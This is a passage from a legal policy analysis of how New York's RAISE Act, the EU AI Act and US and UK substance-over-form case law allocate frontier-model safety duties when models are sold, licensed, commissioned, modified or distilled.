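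A company that made a distilled frontier model would not have become a large developer unless it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. If Buyer's student cost $20 million, a tenth of Maker's run, the student would have been a frontier model, but Buyer would have had no duties under the act. Buyer would have become a large developer only after more than five such runs. The journalist Issie Lapowsky, who covered the governor's rewrite for the publication Transformer in December 2025, reported that the clause was meant to keep companies like the Chinese developer DeepSeek subject to New York's rules. As written, it would have done that only if DeepSeek's total spending on computing for frontier models had passed $100 million. The clause's main effect would probably have been to make the largest labs write safety protocols for the smaller models they distilled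 from their own best ones.

A buyer can also reduce the training it needs by adding untrained parameters to a purchased model and training the enlarged model, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate takes 20% to 76% less computing than starting from scratch. Or it can leave the weights alone and use more computing for each answer. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training. Neither version of the RAISE Act counts computing used for answers.

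### What the 2026 amendment put in their place

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the June text on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, introduced the agreed changes in January as A9449, and Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026. New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the whole June article and substitutes a new one, so the transfer and distillation clauses will never apply.

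The new definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer are California's, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical. The table shows who owes the full duties under each version. It assumes that Buyer has never trained a frontier model, that Maker's run cost $200 million, and that Maker's revenue, including any sale price or fee, does not exceed $500 million.

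| Deal | June 2025 text | Text in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Maker | Maker, because Buyer's revenue now counts |
| Weights purchase with every right | Buyer | Nobody |
| Weights purchase, Maker keeps one right | Maker | Nobody |
| Commissioned training | Buyer if Maker transfers every right; otherwise usually Maker | Buyer, if it is a frontier developer, which is unclear |
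| Exclusive licence | Maker | Nobody, unless the licence gives Buyer control of Maker |
| Output purchase | Maker | Nobody |
| Purchase of outputs for distillation | Maker for the original; nobody for Buyer's model until Buyer's total spending passes $100 million | Nobody |

Most of the difference comes from the revenue test, not from the loss of the transfer clause. Under the June text, Maker was a large developer because of what it had spent, so some company owed the duties in nearly every row. Maker now owes only the light duties. The new civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not fine Maker under those provisions if it failed to publish its short report.

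The amendment also exempts accredited New York universities doing AI research, this time without a clause covering later sales. A company could buy a frontier model from a university laboratory, and neither would have any duties under the Act.

One provision does mention changes of ownership. Like the federal FRONTIER bill, the Act requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement. According to the text on the New York State Senate's website, they must renew it every two years and whenever "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". As in the federal bill, the statement need not identify the model transferred or its buyer. Maker is small, so it has no statement to renew.

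A passage on penalties is worded more broadly, setting a fine of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement. The Act never defines "large frontier model", and the penalty applies only if the person was required to file a statement, a duty that falls on large frontier developers.

### The stated reasons

Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the June bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In her public statement, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, she praised the law for "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The amendment's findings concern transparency,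 public trust and timely incident reports.

None of these reasons deals with buyers of models or with distillation. The transfer clause could fairly be called unspecific, since it did not say what counted as full rights, but nobody in the published record made that complaint. More likely, the clause was dropped because the governor wanted California's text, which never had a transfer clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a reported threat to substitute the California law or veto the bill, followed by a compromise that kept several of New York's provisions. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that AI companies had been pressing for a closer match with California's SB 53.

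The distillation clause may have given New York little power over Chinese developers, although one of Lapowsky's unnamed sources said of the rewrite that dropped it, "They just let China off the hook." Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) points out that the attorney general has no practical way to get records or penalties from a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States. The transfer clause would have been more useful against a foreign lab, because it would have given New York a domestic buyer to pursue, at least when the lab sold all its rights.

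Hochul's memorandum also allowed a developer reporting an incident with a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" to describe the limits of its own knowledge. That passage, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), left the duty to report with the original developer. A9449, as Bores introduced it, had no such provision.

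### What "acting in concert" and rulemaking could still do

The rewritten act still defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", one of the few passages kept from the earlier version. This could matter a good deal for commissioned training. If Buyer sets the size of the run and pays for the chips while Maker's staff do the work, the attorney general could treat the two as one person who trained a frontier model and used the computing. The group's revenue would be about $20 billion, so it would count as large. The same argument could apply where Maker trains to 0.8 × 10^26 operations and Buyer adds 0.3 × 10^26, if they planned both stages together. It could also apply to an incognito teacher that Maker trained to Buyer's order.

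Treating Buyer and Maker as a group acting in concert probably wouldn't help with an ordinary purchase. They would have to have acted together in the training, and Buyer had no part in that if it first approached Maker after the model was finished. Every sale involves some cooperation, so if a contract were enough, each customer of a frontier lab would form a group with it. The phrase also ends a long list of kinds of organisation, so a court might take it to mean informal associations, not two companies dealing at arm's length. Even if the argument succeeded, the Act does not settle which member of the group would write the framework or pay the fine.

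The new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It also decides what goes into the disclosure statement, so it could require a large frontier developer to name each model it sells and the buyer. It could define "control", or provide that a customer who specifies and funds a training run has "initiated" it and "used" the computing through a contractor. These rules would interpret words already in the Act, and they would settle some of the hardest questions about commissioned training.

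The office could not easily classify a company that only bought a finished model as a frontier developer. The phrase "trained, or initiated the training of" cannot be read to cover buying a model, and the legislature has just removed the transfer clause, which did. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on smoking, partly because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on such rules. A regulation that restored the transfer clause would face a similar objection. The office can still recommend changes to the Act in the annual reports it must produce from 2028.

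The office is only now starting work. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September and the governor's remark that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The Act's text on additional requirements mentions only reporting and publication, so requiring such safeguards might need new legislation. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), registration was open by November 18, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced an enforcement unit the day before. Large frontier developers will share the office's running costs, so a company that buys its models and stays outside that definition also leaves its competitors to pay for the regulator.

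## The EU AI Act: duties on whoever places the model on the market

The EU AI Act's duties apply when a model is placed on the EU market, not when it is trained. They fall on the provider, which Article 3(3) defines as anyone that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. Placing a model on the market means being the first to supply it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. The provider's location makes no difference. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that lawmakers left these definitions unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

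Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties do not apply to open-weight models without systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also test it adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

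The Act has no revenue test for these duties. Training Maker's model took thirty times the European compute threshold, so once Maker sells the model in Europe, it has the same duties Buyer would have. Maker can be an uncovered producer only if it never enters the European market itself, or if the European Commission can't enforce the duties against it.

The market-based trigger also misses models kept for internal research, which the American training-based triggers catch. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could therefore train a model, however large, use it only for its own research and have no duties under the Act, although California would already treat that company as a frontier developer.

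### Buying a model and having one developed

Commissioned training, the hardest deal to classify under SB 53, is one of the easiest under the EU AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company is the provider if it has another company develop a model on its behalf and then puts that model on the market. Buyer is therefore the provider even if it asked only for "a good coding model by June" and let Maker choose the size of the training run. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which has the last word on what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

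Buying a finished model does not fit the definition well. In ordinary English, to have a model developed is to cause someone to develop it, and Maker had finished its model before Buyer called. EU product law supports this reading. Its standard definition of a manufacturer also covers a company that "has" a product made, and a separate rule treats an importer or distributor as the manufacturer if it sells a product under its own name. That rule would hardly be necessary if buying and rebranding a finished product already counted as having it made. The AI Act has a similar rebranding rule for high-risk AI systems but none for general-purpose models.

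However, a narrow reading of "provider" can leave a model without one. Suppose Maker sells its weights to Buyer in the United States, and Buyer is the first to offer the model in Europe, under its own brand. On the narrow reading, neither company is the provider, because Maker did not place the model on the European market and Buyer neither developed it nor had it developed. To avoid this result, a court could read "has developed" broadly, or it could treat Maker as having placed the model on the market through Buyer.

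If Maker supplies a model outside the EU and Buyer sells a system containing it inside the EU, the European Commission considers that sale to place the model on the market, with Maker as the model's provider. Buyer is the provider only of the system. For an ordinary chatbot, Buyer's duties are little more than telling users that they are talking to a machine and marking the output as artificial.

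If Maker has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products, but Buyer sells its product there anyway, Buyer becomes the provider of the model instead. This stretches Article 3(3), because Buyer still has neither developed the model nor ordered it, but it ensures that one of the companies has the provider's duties. Buyer must then document how Maker trained the model, although Maker, no longer a provider, has no duty under the Act to tell it.

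Few buyers who plan to sell in Europe would sign such an exclusion, so it matters most for models that companies download under a standard licence. Meta's terms for its open-weight Llama 4 models (2025) withheld the licence for the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, but not from European users of products containing them. An American company could therefore build Llama 4 into an app and sell the app in Europe. Meta's exclusion is probably too narrow to make the app's seller the provider in Meta's place.

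The table applies the guidelines to the six deals. It assumes that both companies are based outside the EU, that Maker's model took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that Buyer builds the resulting model into a product and sells it in Europe with Maker's permission.

| Deal | Who is the model's provider? | Does Buyer owe the model duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Maker, now Buyer's subsidiary | Only through Maker |
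| Weights purchase | Maker | No |
| Commissioned training | Buyer | Yes |
| Exclusive licence | Maker | No |
| Output purchase | Maker | No |
| Purchase of outputs for distillation | Buyer, for its new model | Yes |

In every row, some company owes the full duties, a much better result than under SB 53 or the rewritten RAISE Act. But in three rows that company is Maker alone. After Buyer purchases the weights, Maker must keep assessing and reducing the model's risks, even though the working copy is on Buyer's machines. If Maker is a foreign lab with no assets in Europe, Buyer's best way to avoid the duties is to make sure the contract does not exclude the EU.

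### The one-third test for further training

A buyer can also become a provider by changing the model. The Act does not say how much change is enough, so the European Commission set a test: a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The Commission reasons that a change this large probably alters what the model can do, and that the original provider could not have foreseen the new risks.

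For Maker's model of 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 1 × 10^26. If Buyer adds 0.2 × 10^26, it has used under 7% of the original computing and has no duties as a modifier. In the variant where Maker's model took 0.8 × 10^26, the threshold is about 0.27 × 10^26. Adding 0.2 × 10^26 still leaves Buyer below it, but adding 0.3 × 10^26 makes Buyer the provider of a model with systemic risk. Buyer must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the testing, incident and security duties. Its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data only have to cover the modification.

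Under California's definitions, this modified model of 1.1 × 10^26 operations may have no frontier developer. The European test avoids this result because it compares Buyer's contribution with Maker's, and the original model's systemic-risk status carries over to the new one.

If Buyer does not know how much computing Maker used and cannot estimate it, the line drops to a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Buyer's 0.2 × 10^26 is six times that. Buyer therefore has a good reason to demand the figure from Maker, and Maker could charge for it. Since the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, a company close to the line has some room to choose its estimate.

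A third is a high threshold compared with the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos suggested, and the European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach it at present. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less than a third of the original computing, yet it may change the danger more than months of further training on code. The guidelines leave some flexibility, because the third is only an "indicative criterion" for whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing the safeguards meets this broader criterion. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure as the rule itself and says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

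Buyer might also avoid the test by splitting the work among three subsidiaries, each adding 30% of the original computing in turn. The guidelines don't settle whether the three contributions count together. The Commission could fall back on its broader criterion, since the final model would differ greatly from Maker's.

### Distillation under a lower threshold

Buyer's distilled student model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, is below the US threshold but three times the European one. Buyer developed the model and sells it, so Buyer owes the full duties even without a special rule for distillation. To get below 10^25, Buyer would need a thirtyfold saving in compute, well beyond the tenfold allowance that Pistillo and Villalobos recommend.

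Distillation works better for Buyer in the 0.8 × 10^26 variant, where a tenfold saving brings the student down to 8 × 10^24 operations. The student is still a general-purpose model, because it exceeds the European Commission's guideline figure of 10^23, but the Act no longer presumes that it poses systemic risk. The Commission leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total but counts the computing used to generate the teacher's answers, including answers the developer threw away, unless the answers are publicly accessible.

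That can matter if Buyer purchases enough answers. Suppose Maker's model uses a trillion parameters to produce each token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. At roughly two operations per parameter, a trillion tokens would take 2 × 10^24 operations, and a few trillion more would push Buyer's student over 10^25. Only Maker knows how many answers it discarded, so Buyer would again depend on a figure from its supplier. If Maker published the answers, the Commission would no longer count the computing used to produce them, but Buyer's competitors could train on them too.

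Maker's own model, the teacher, may escape the Act. If Maker delivers the teacher's answers in the United States and only the student reaches Europe, nobody has placed the teacher on the European market. The European rules then cover the student, which is the model people use, but they don't require anyone to test the teacher.

### High-risk systems and changes of role

Article 25 deals more directly with buyers, but only when the AI system is or becomes high-risk. An AI system is a working product, usually a model with software around it, and the high-risk category includes many systems for hiring, credit and education. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. If Buyer takes Maker's general chatbot and sells it to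 banks for scoring loan applicants, Buyer is the provider of the scoring system.

Maker then stops being the provider of that system but must help Buyer comply. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This is close to a full transfer clause because it moves the information along with the duties, whereas New York's dropped clause moved only the duties.

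Maker can avoid having to help Buyer by clearly specifying that its system is not to become high-risk. Read literally, that exception also applies to the sentence that releases Maker, so Maker and Buyer might both be providers. The rebranding rule has an exception too, for contracts that allocate the duties differently, so Buyer could put its name on Maker's high-risk system and leave Maker to comply.

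Yew and colleagues describe three ways of sidestepping the Act: staying outside its scope, using its exemptions, and moving into a category with lighter duties. Article 25 mainly allows the third, because companies can choose their role by how they describe and modify a system. A provider can define its product's intended purpose narrowly, so that a customer who does something slightly different becomes the provider. A customer can adapt a high-risk system with written instructions instead of fine-tuning it, and argue that it has not substantially modified the system, even if the effect is the same. Yew and colleagues found a similar pattern in European privacy law, where Microsoft argued that a school had to inform students about the use of their data.

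The argument about written instructions is strongest where the system was already high-risk. It would not help Buyer with the chatbot for banks, because the rule on changed purposes does not require any technical change. Buyer could become the provider by selling the chatbot for credit scoring, even if it left Maker's weights untouched.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it. The Act exempts suppliers of most open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. If a company built a hiring tool on a Chinese open-weight model that it had downloaded, the Act would require a contract that the two parties don't have, and the supplier might never respond to a request for one.

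The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delays these provisions. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as machinery, start in August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

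### Importers, representatives and enforcement

Product laws often make importers responsible for what foreign manufacturers do, as the EU's carbon charge does for some imported goods. The AI Act also puts duties on importers, but it defines them as companies in the EU that place a foreign company's AI *system* on the market, so no importer duty covers a general-purpose model on its own. A European company that brings in a foreign frontier model does not have to check whether the developer has tested it.

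Instead, the Act relies on the EU representative that foreign providers must appoint. Under Article 54, the representative must verify that the provider has met its duties, keep the documentation for ten years and deal with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the Office why. The article does not require the representative to pay the provider's fines.

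The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Buyer could be fined up to $600 million and Maker up to €15 million, which is over a third of Maker's annual revenue, though the Commission might not be able to collect it. Providers of models that reached the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so buying an older model can also mean a later deadline.

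The one Omnibus change that matters for a share purchase widens the AI Office's supervision without changing the duties. The Office previously supervised a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider had developed both. It now also does so if the two providers belong to the same "undertaking", EU competition law's term for a single economic unit, often a whole corporate group. If Buyer acquires Maker, the two can't split supervision by keeping the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. National authorities still supervise some sectors, such as law enforcement.

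### Outputs used in Europe

A company in Europe can benefit from a foreign AI system that never enters the EU. Article 2(1)(c) therefore extends the Act to foreign providers and deployers of AI systems "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A deployer is a company that uses a system under its own authority.

Recital 22, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, justifies this with an example. A company in the EU sends data to a contractor abroad, which processes it with a high-risk AI system and returns only the result. Suppose Buyer's Paris office sends 10,000 job applications to Maker in the United States, where Maker's system ranks the candidates and produces a shortlist. Maker has not sold the system in Europe or used it there, yet the shortlist decides which people in Europe get interviews. According to the recital, the Act extends to such cases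 to "prevent the circumvention of this Regulation".

The provision brings Maker under the Act, but it may leave Buyer with no duties. If Maker runs the system under its own authority, Maker is both provider and deployer, and Buyer is only a customer receiving a list. Buyer would be a deployer if it controlled how the ranking worked, for example by setting the criteria and deciding when to run the system. The recital keeps outsourced work within the Act's scope, but the company that ordered the work can still avoid the duties.

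Article 2(1)(c) also applies only to AI systems. The duties on general-purpose models apply only if someone places the model on the European market, and buying a file of answers does not look like buying a model. The European Commission partly closes this gap. Its examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes essential to a service for third parties. If Maker runs Buyer's prompts itself and sends the answers to Paris, then in the Commission's view it has probably placed the model on the market. Maker could reply that Article 3 refers to supplying a model, and that Buyer never had access to one.

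Yew and colleagues argue that companies could still put a person or a conventional program between the AI output and Europe. In their "human wrapper", people outside the EU use results from AI systems, also outside the EU, to make a decision that affects someone in Europe. The company then argues that Europe received a human decision rather than an AI output. In a software version, several AI classifiers label the speech, images and sound in a video. A conventional rule-based program outside the EU merges the labels into one tag, and European users receive only that tag, which they use for searching.

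The human wrapper is a weak defence if the person merely approves the ranking. In the recruitment example, a clerk in Ohio who copied Maker's shortlist into an email would add nothing, and a court could easily find that Buyer was using the system's output. The defence is harder to rebut if the clerk interviews candidates and rejects half the system's suggestions. The recital mentions output "intended to be used in the Union", which might help against a company that planned the whole arrangement for a European client. In the software case, the final tag depends entirely on the classifiers, so it seems natural to treat the tag as an AI output, but the Act does not specify how much processing it takes before a result no longer counts as the system's output.

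Yew and colleagues recommend that lawmakers clarify that such arrangements remain in scope, by amendment or perhaps through technical standards. An amendment would be safer because a standard, which sets out how providers can comply, cannot make a company a provider if the Act does not.

### Could the principle against abuse of law fill the gaps?

Under a general principle of EU law developed by the Court of Justice, nobody may rely on EU rules abusively. Unlike the statutory anti-avoidance rules in some countries' tax codes, this principle applies even if the particular law has no provision for it. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company claimed export refunds for potato and starch products that it had sold to Switzerland. The goods then came back to Germany, unaltered and on the same vehicles. The company had met the written conditions for the refund, but the Court held that it would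 still have to repay the money if the purpose of the rules had not been achieved (the objective element) and the company had intended to gain an advantage by creating those conditions artificially (the subjective element).

The Court applied the principle to value added tax in *Halifax* (2006). A British bank could recover less than 5% of the tax on its purchases, so it routed the construction of call centres through other companies in its group to recover much more. The Court held that abuse requires a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the rules, and objective evidence that obtaining it was the essential aim of the transactions. If both are present, the authorities can redefine the transactions as they would have stood without the abuse. But the prohibition does not apply where the activity may have some explanation other than the tax advantage.

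An ordinary purchase from Maker would probably pass this test. The objective element is arguable, since the Act aims to have someone able to assess and reduce a model's risks, and Maker may no longer be able to do that after selling the weights. But Maker is a real lab, and Buyer has an obvious commercial reason to want a finished model. Choosing a favourable legal position is also not abusive in itself. In *Centros* (1999), the Court held that a Danish couple's registration of a company in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital rule was not in itself an abuse, although they intended to trade only in Denmark.

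The principle is more promising against contrived arrangements. If Buyer splits its further training among three subsidiaries that have no other purpose, the corporate structure would itself be evidence of its aim. The principle might also apply if Buyer funds a start-up entirely and holds an option to buy its model if the model meets Buyer's specification. Formally, Buyer has ordered nothing, but a court might treat it as having had the model developed.

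Even then, Buyer's case would differ from Emsland-Stärke and Halifax, where the companies claimed a benefit from the authorities and the remedy was to refuse it or take it back. Buyer would only be denying that it is a provider. The principle fits more naturally where a company relies on an exemption, such as the one for research, because a court can withhold the exemption. Making Buyer a provider would impose new duties on it, and a court might hesitate to do that without clearer words in the Act. The Commission would also struggle to fine Buyer for the period before such a ruling, because the Court held in both cases that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

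## Substance over form: who is really the owner or the maker

British and American courts have heard the buyer's argument that it does not owe the duties for more than a century, mostly in tax cases. They have sometimes placed the duty on someone other than the person named in the documents. Lawyers call this approach substance over form, which means judging a transaction by what it does and not by its legal label.

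### A company that lasted six days

Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United had passed them to her directly, their whole value would have been a dividend, taxable as ordinary income. Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering* recounts that United instead formed a new company, Averill, on September 18, 1928, and transferred the Monitor shares to it three days later. Averill issued all its shares to Gregory. On September 24 it dissolved and gave her the Monitor shares, which she immediately sold for about $133,000.

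The tax code did not tax shares that an owner received in a "reorganization", which it defined to include a company's transfer of assets to another company that its own shareholders controlled. United had made such a transfer, so Gregory treated the Averill shares as tax-free. She reported only a capital gain of about $76,000 from the winding-up, which was taxed at a lower rate.

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Gregory. The Court accepted that anyone may reduce their taxes by lawful means, so her motive did not settle the case. It asked whether what she had done, "apart from the tax motive, was the thing which the statute intended." The Court took a reorganisation to mean a rearrangement of a business, and Averill, the company she had set up, had no business and was never going to have one. Judge Learned Hand had reached the same result in the court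 below. Taxpayers' lawyers still quote his remark that there is "not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes."

Averill was a validly formed company, and nobody had lied about it. The Court still ruled against Gregory because her transaction was not a "reorganization" within the meaning of the statute. But everyone agreed that Gregory was the taxpayer, whereas Buyer and a regulator would dispute which company owes the duty.

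### Empty buildings and shell tenants

England charges business rates, a tax on commercial property, on empty buildings as well as occupied ones. The "owner" of an empty building owes the tax, and the statute defines the owner as "the person entitled to possession of it". Some landlords tried to avoid the tax by granting a short lease to a shell company with no assets, so that the shell became entitled to possession. In one version of the scheme, the landlord then put the shell into liquidation, because companies in liquidation were exempt. In the other, the shell ran up a tax bill and then dissolved, and the lease passed to the Crown, often long before the local council noticed.

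Two councils sued the landlords in *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and others v Rossendale Borough Council and another* (2021), known as *Rossendale*, in test cases for 55 similar claims. Both sides agreed that the leases were genuine and gave the shells a legal right to possession. The UK Supreme Court still ruled unanimously that the landlords might owe the tax, and sent the claims to trial. The Court reasoned that Parliament had taxed empty buildings to get them back into use, so it must have aimed the tax at whoever could do that "in the real world". The shells could not, because nobody ever meant them to use or let the buildings. The Court read "entitled to possession" as a real and practical entitlement, which the landlords had kept.

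This case is much closer to the problem of Buyer and Maker than Gregory's is, because the Court moved a duty from one company to another without any new words in the statute.

The Court of Appeal has since refused to confine the ruling to extreme cases. In *Emeraldshaw Limited v Sheffield Magistrates' Court* (2025), a company bought a warehouse and let part of it the same day to an organisation called Space to Help, relying on a tax exemption for charities. During the tenancies, the company demolished an office building on the site, rebuilt the premises as four units and arranged commercial tenants for them. It argued that *Rossendale* applied only where landlords had abused company or insolvency law. The court disagreed and restated the rule that whoever has the legal right to possession is the owner, unless they have no real or practical ability to use that right and received it only to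 avoid the tax. Space to Help was not the owner because it met both conditions of that exception.

*City of London v 48th Street Holdings* concerned a company that moved boxes of worthless contents into empty offices for six weeks at a time. Each six weeks of occupation entitled the landlord to another three months' tax relief, which cut the tax bill by about two thirds. The scheme's promoter put its clients' savings at over £500 million. In July 2026, the Court of Appeal held that placing boxes in a building solely to count as occupying it does not amount to occupation. It overruled a 2018 High Court decision, which had upheld the same scheme partly because the transactions were genuine.

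Suppose a trust friendly to Buyer sets up a shell lab with no staff. Buyer's engineers train the model on Buyer's chips, and the shell signs everything as the developer, hands over the weights and closes. If Buyer does not control the trust, the shell is not Buyer's affiliate and owes only light duties under SB 53. A court that followed *Rossendale* could hold that Buyer had trained the model, since the shell could not have done so and existed only to escape the duties.

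Maker is different from that shell. It hired the staff, designed the model and finished the training before Buyer contacted it. It had real control over the training, and it did not train the model to help Buyer avoid a duty. Even if a court applied the English rule as broadly as possible, it could still find that Maker was the developer.

The councils' second argument failed. They asked the Supreme Court to disregard the shells' status as separate companies, arguing that the landlords had used them to evade a debt. But the tax accrues day by day, so a landlord that grants a lease today escapes only future tax, which it does not yet owe. A Buyer that drops a planned training run before starting it and buys a model instead is in much the same position, because the duty it escapes had not yet arisen.

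### Who manufactured the sun visors?

American courts have dealt with the same question about makers. For much of the twentieth century, the United States charged a percentage tax on the first sale of goods such as cameras and car accessories by their "manufacturer, producer, or importer". If a company contracted out production, the factory charged the company less than the company charged its own customers, so the company had a reason to argue that the factory was the manufacturer.

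Under Treasury Regulation 48.0-2, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the customer is the manufacturer, rather than the company that does the work, if the customer supplies the materials and keeps title to them and to the finished article. The regulation gives this as an example of "certain circumstances", so the courts had to work out the others.

A precedent dates from the First World War, when Congress imposed a 12.5% tax on the profits of every "person manufacturing" munitions. In *Carbon Steel Company v. Lewellyn* (1920), Carbon Steel had contracted to supply shells to the British government and had subcontracted most of the nine operations needed to make them. It claimed to be only a seller. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this claim, with two justices dissenting, because reading the statute that way would make it "a practical nullity on account of the ease of its evasion." Carbon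 Steel owned the materials it supplied, kept control throughout and made the profits that Congress meant to tax.

The Seventh Circuit's *Charles Peckat Mfg. Co. v. Jarecki* (1952) concerned a company that owned a patent on a bracket for car sun visors but had no factory. It paid a stamping company $6.30 for each finished visor and sold it for $8.08. The regulation seemed to favour Peckat, because the stamping company bought the steel. The federal appeals court still treated the stamping company's work as piecework and held that Peckat was the manufacturer. Peckat owned the special dies and tools, the stamping company could not sell the visors to anyone else, and the cartons named Peckat as the manufacturer. Peckat also bore the cost of leftover steel if it cancelled an order.

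The First Circuit's *Polaroid Corp. v. United States* (1956) went a little further. Greist, a maker of precision parts, bought all the materials for Polaroid's camera, worked out the production methods, and held title until Polaroid had approved samples from each day's output. The court still treated Polaroid as the manufacturer because it owned the patents, set the quantity, agreed to buy the special tools, and could end the contract without giving a reason, after which Greist could never make the cameras again. Judge Woodbury dissented because he thought that, in ordinary language, Greist had manufactured the cameras and Polaroid had bought them. The trial judge had admitted that the case might be close.

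Acme, a seller of electric juicers, had a weaker case. The workshop that made its juicers had ten employees and no other customer. The workshop ordered parts as Acme's agent. Acme paid the suppliers directly and paid the workshop a flat $10.94 per juicer. Commissioner James Davis, whose opinion the Court of Claims adopted in 1973, listed ten reasons why Acme was the manufacturer. They included Acme's patents, its ownership of the tools and the workshop's lack of any major risk of profit or loss.

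The government lost *Air Lift Co. v. United States* (1968), a case in a federal district court in Michigan about a firm of 12 to 16 people that sold inflatable rubber cylinders for car springs. Air Lift held a patent on this use. It bought the cylinders complete from much larger rubber companies, put them in its own boxes and added instructions and a warranty. The rubber companies supplied the materials, ran the process, took the risks and could sell the same cylinders as boat bumpers or for diving boards. The judge held that the rubber companies were the manufacturers. He wrote that giving the word a special technical meaning in tax law would be "legislating".

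The IRS accepted a similar limit in *Rev. Rul. 76-181* (1976). A customer had bought the patents on a car part and some of the brand names from the company that made it. The maker kept a permanent licence to produce the part and could sell it to anyone, except under the customer's brand. The IRS ruled that the maker was still the manufacturer.

| Product | Who supplied the materials? | Who owned the special tools? | Could the factory sell to others? | Manufacturer |
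|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun visors, 1952 | Factory | Customer | No | Customer |
| Cameras, 1956 | Factory | Customer, which bought them over time | No | Customer |
| Juicers, 1973 | Customer | Customer | No, as long as the customer ordered enough | Customer |
| Rubber cylinders, 1968 | Factory | Factory, except for cheap moulds | Yes, for other uses | Factory |
| Car part, 1976 | Factory | Factory | Yes, except under the customer's brand | Factory |

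In these cases, the customer was the manufacturer whenever the factory could not sell the product to anyone else. Neither owning a patent nor putting a brand on the box was enough. The regulation mentions only materials and title, but materials did not decide the cases.

### Commissioned training as contract manufacturing

Most of these facts have equivalents in a training run. The materials are the data and computing power, and the equivalent of title to half-finished goods is rights in the versions of the weights that a lab saves during training. The risk falls on whoever pays if the run fails or takes twice the planned number of operations.

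Suppose Buyer orders a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, rents the chips in its own name and supplies the data. It owns every saved version of the weights, pays Maker's costs plus a fixed fee and forbids Maker to keep a copy. This closely resembles Acme's contract with its workshop, and under the excise cases Buyer would be the maker. *Carbon Steel* would also help a regulator show that Buyer "used" the computing, which is SB 53's other condition, because the Court accepted in that case that a company can manufacture through other people's labour and machines.

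Suppose Buyer offers a fixed price for "a good coding model by June", and Maker chooses the data, rents the chips and pays for any cost overrun. This arrangement looks more like *Air Lift*. If Buyer also takes every right in the result, a regulator could cite *Polaroid*, since Greist had also bought its own materials and chosen its own methods. But Greist could not lawfully make the cameras for anyone else, because Polaroid held the patents. Maker could use the same methods to train a similar model for another customer, unless the contract forbids it.

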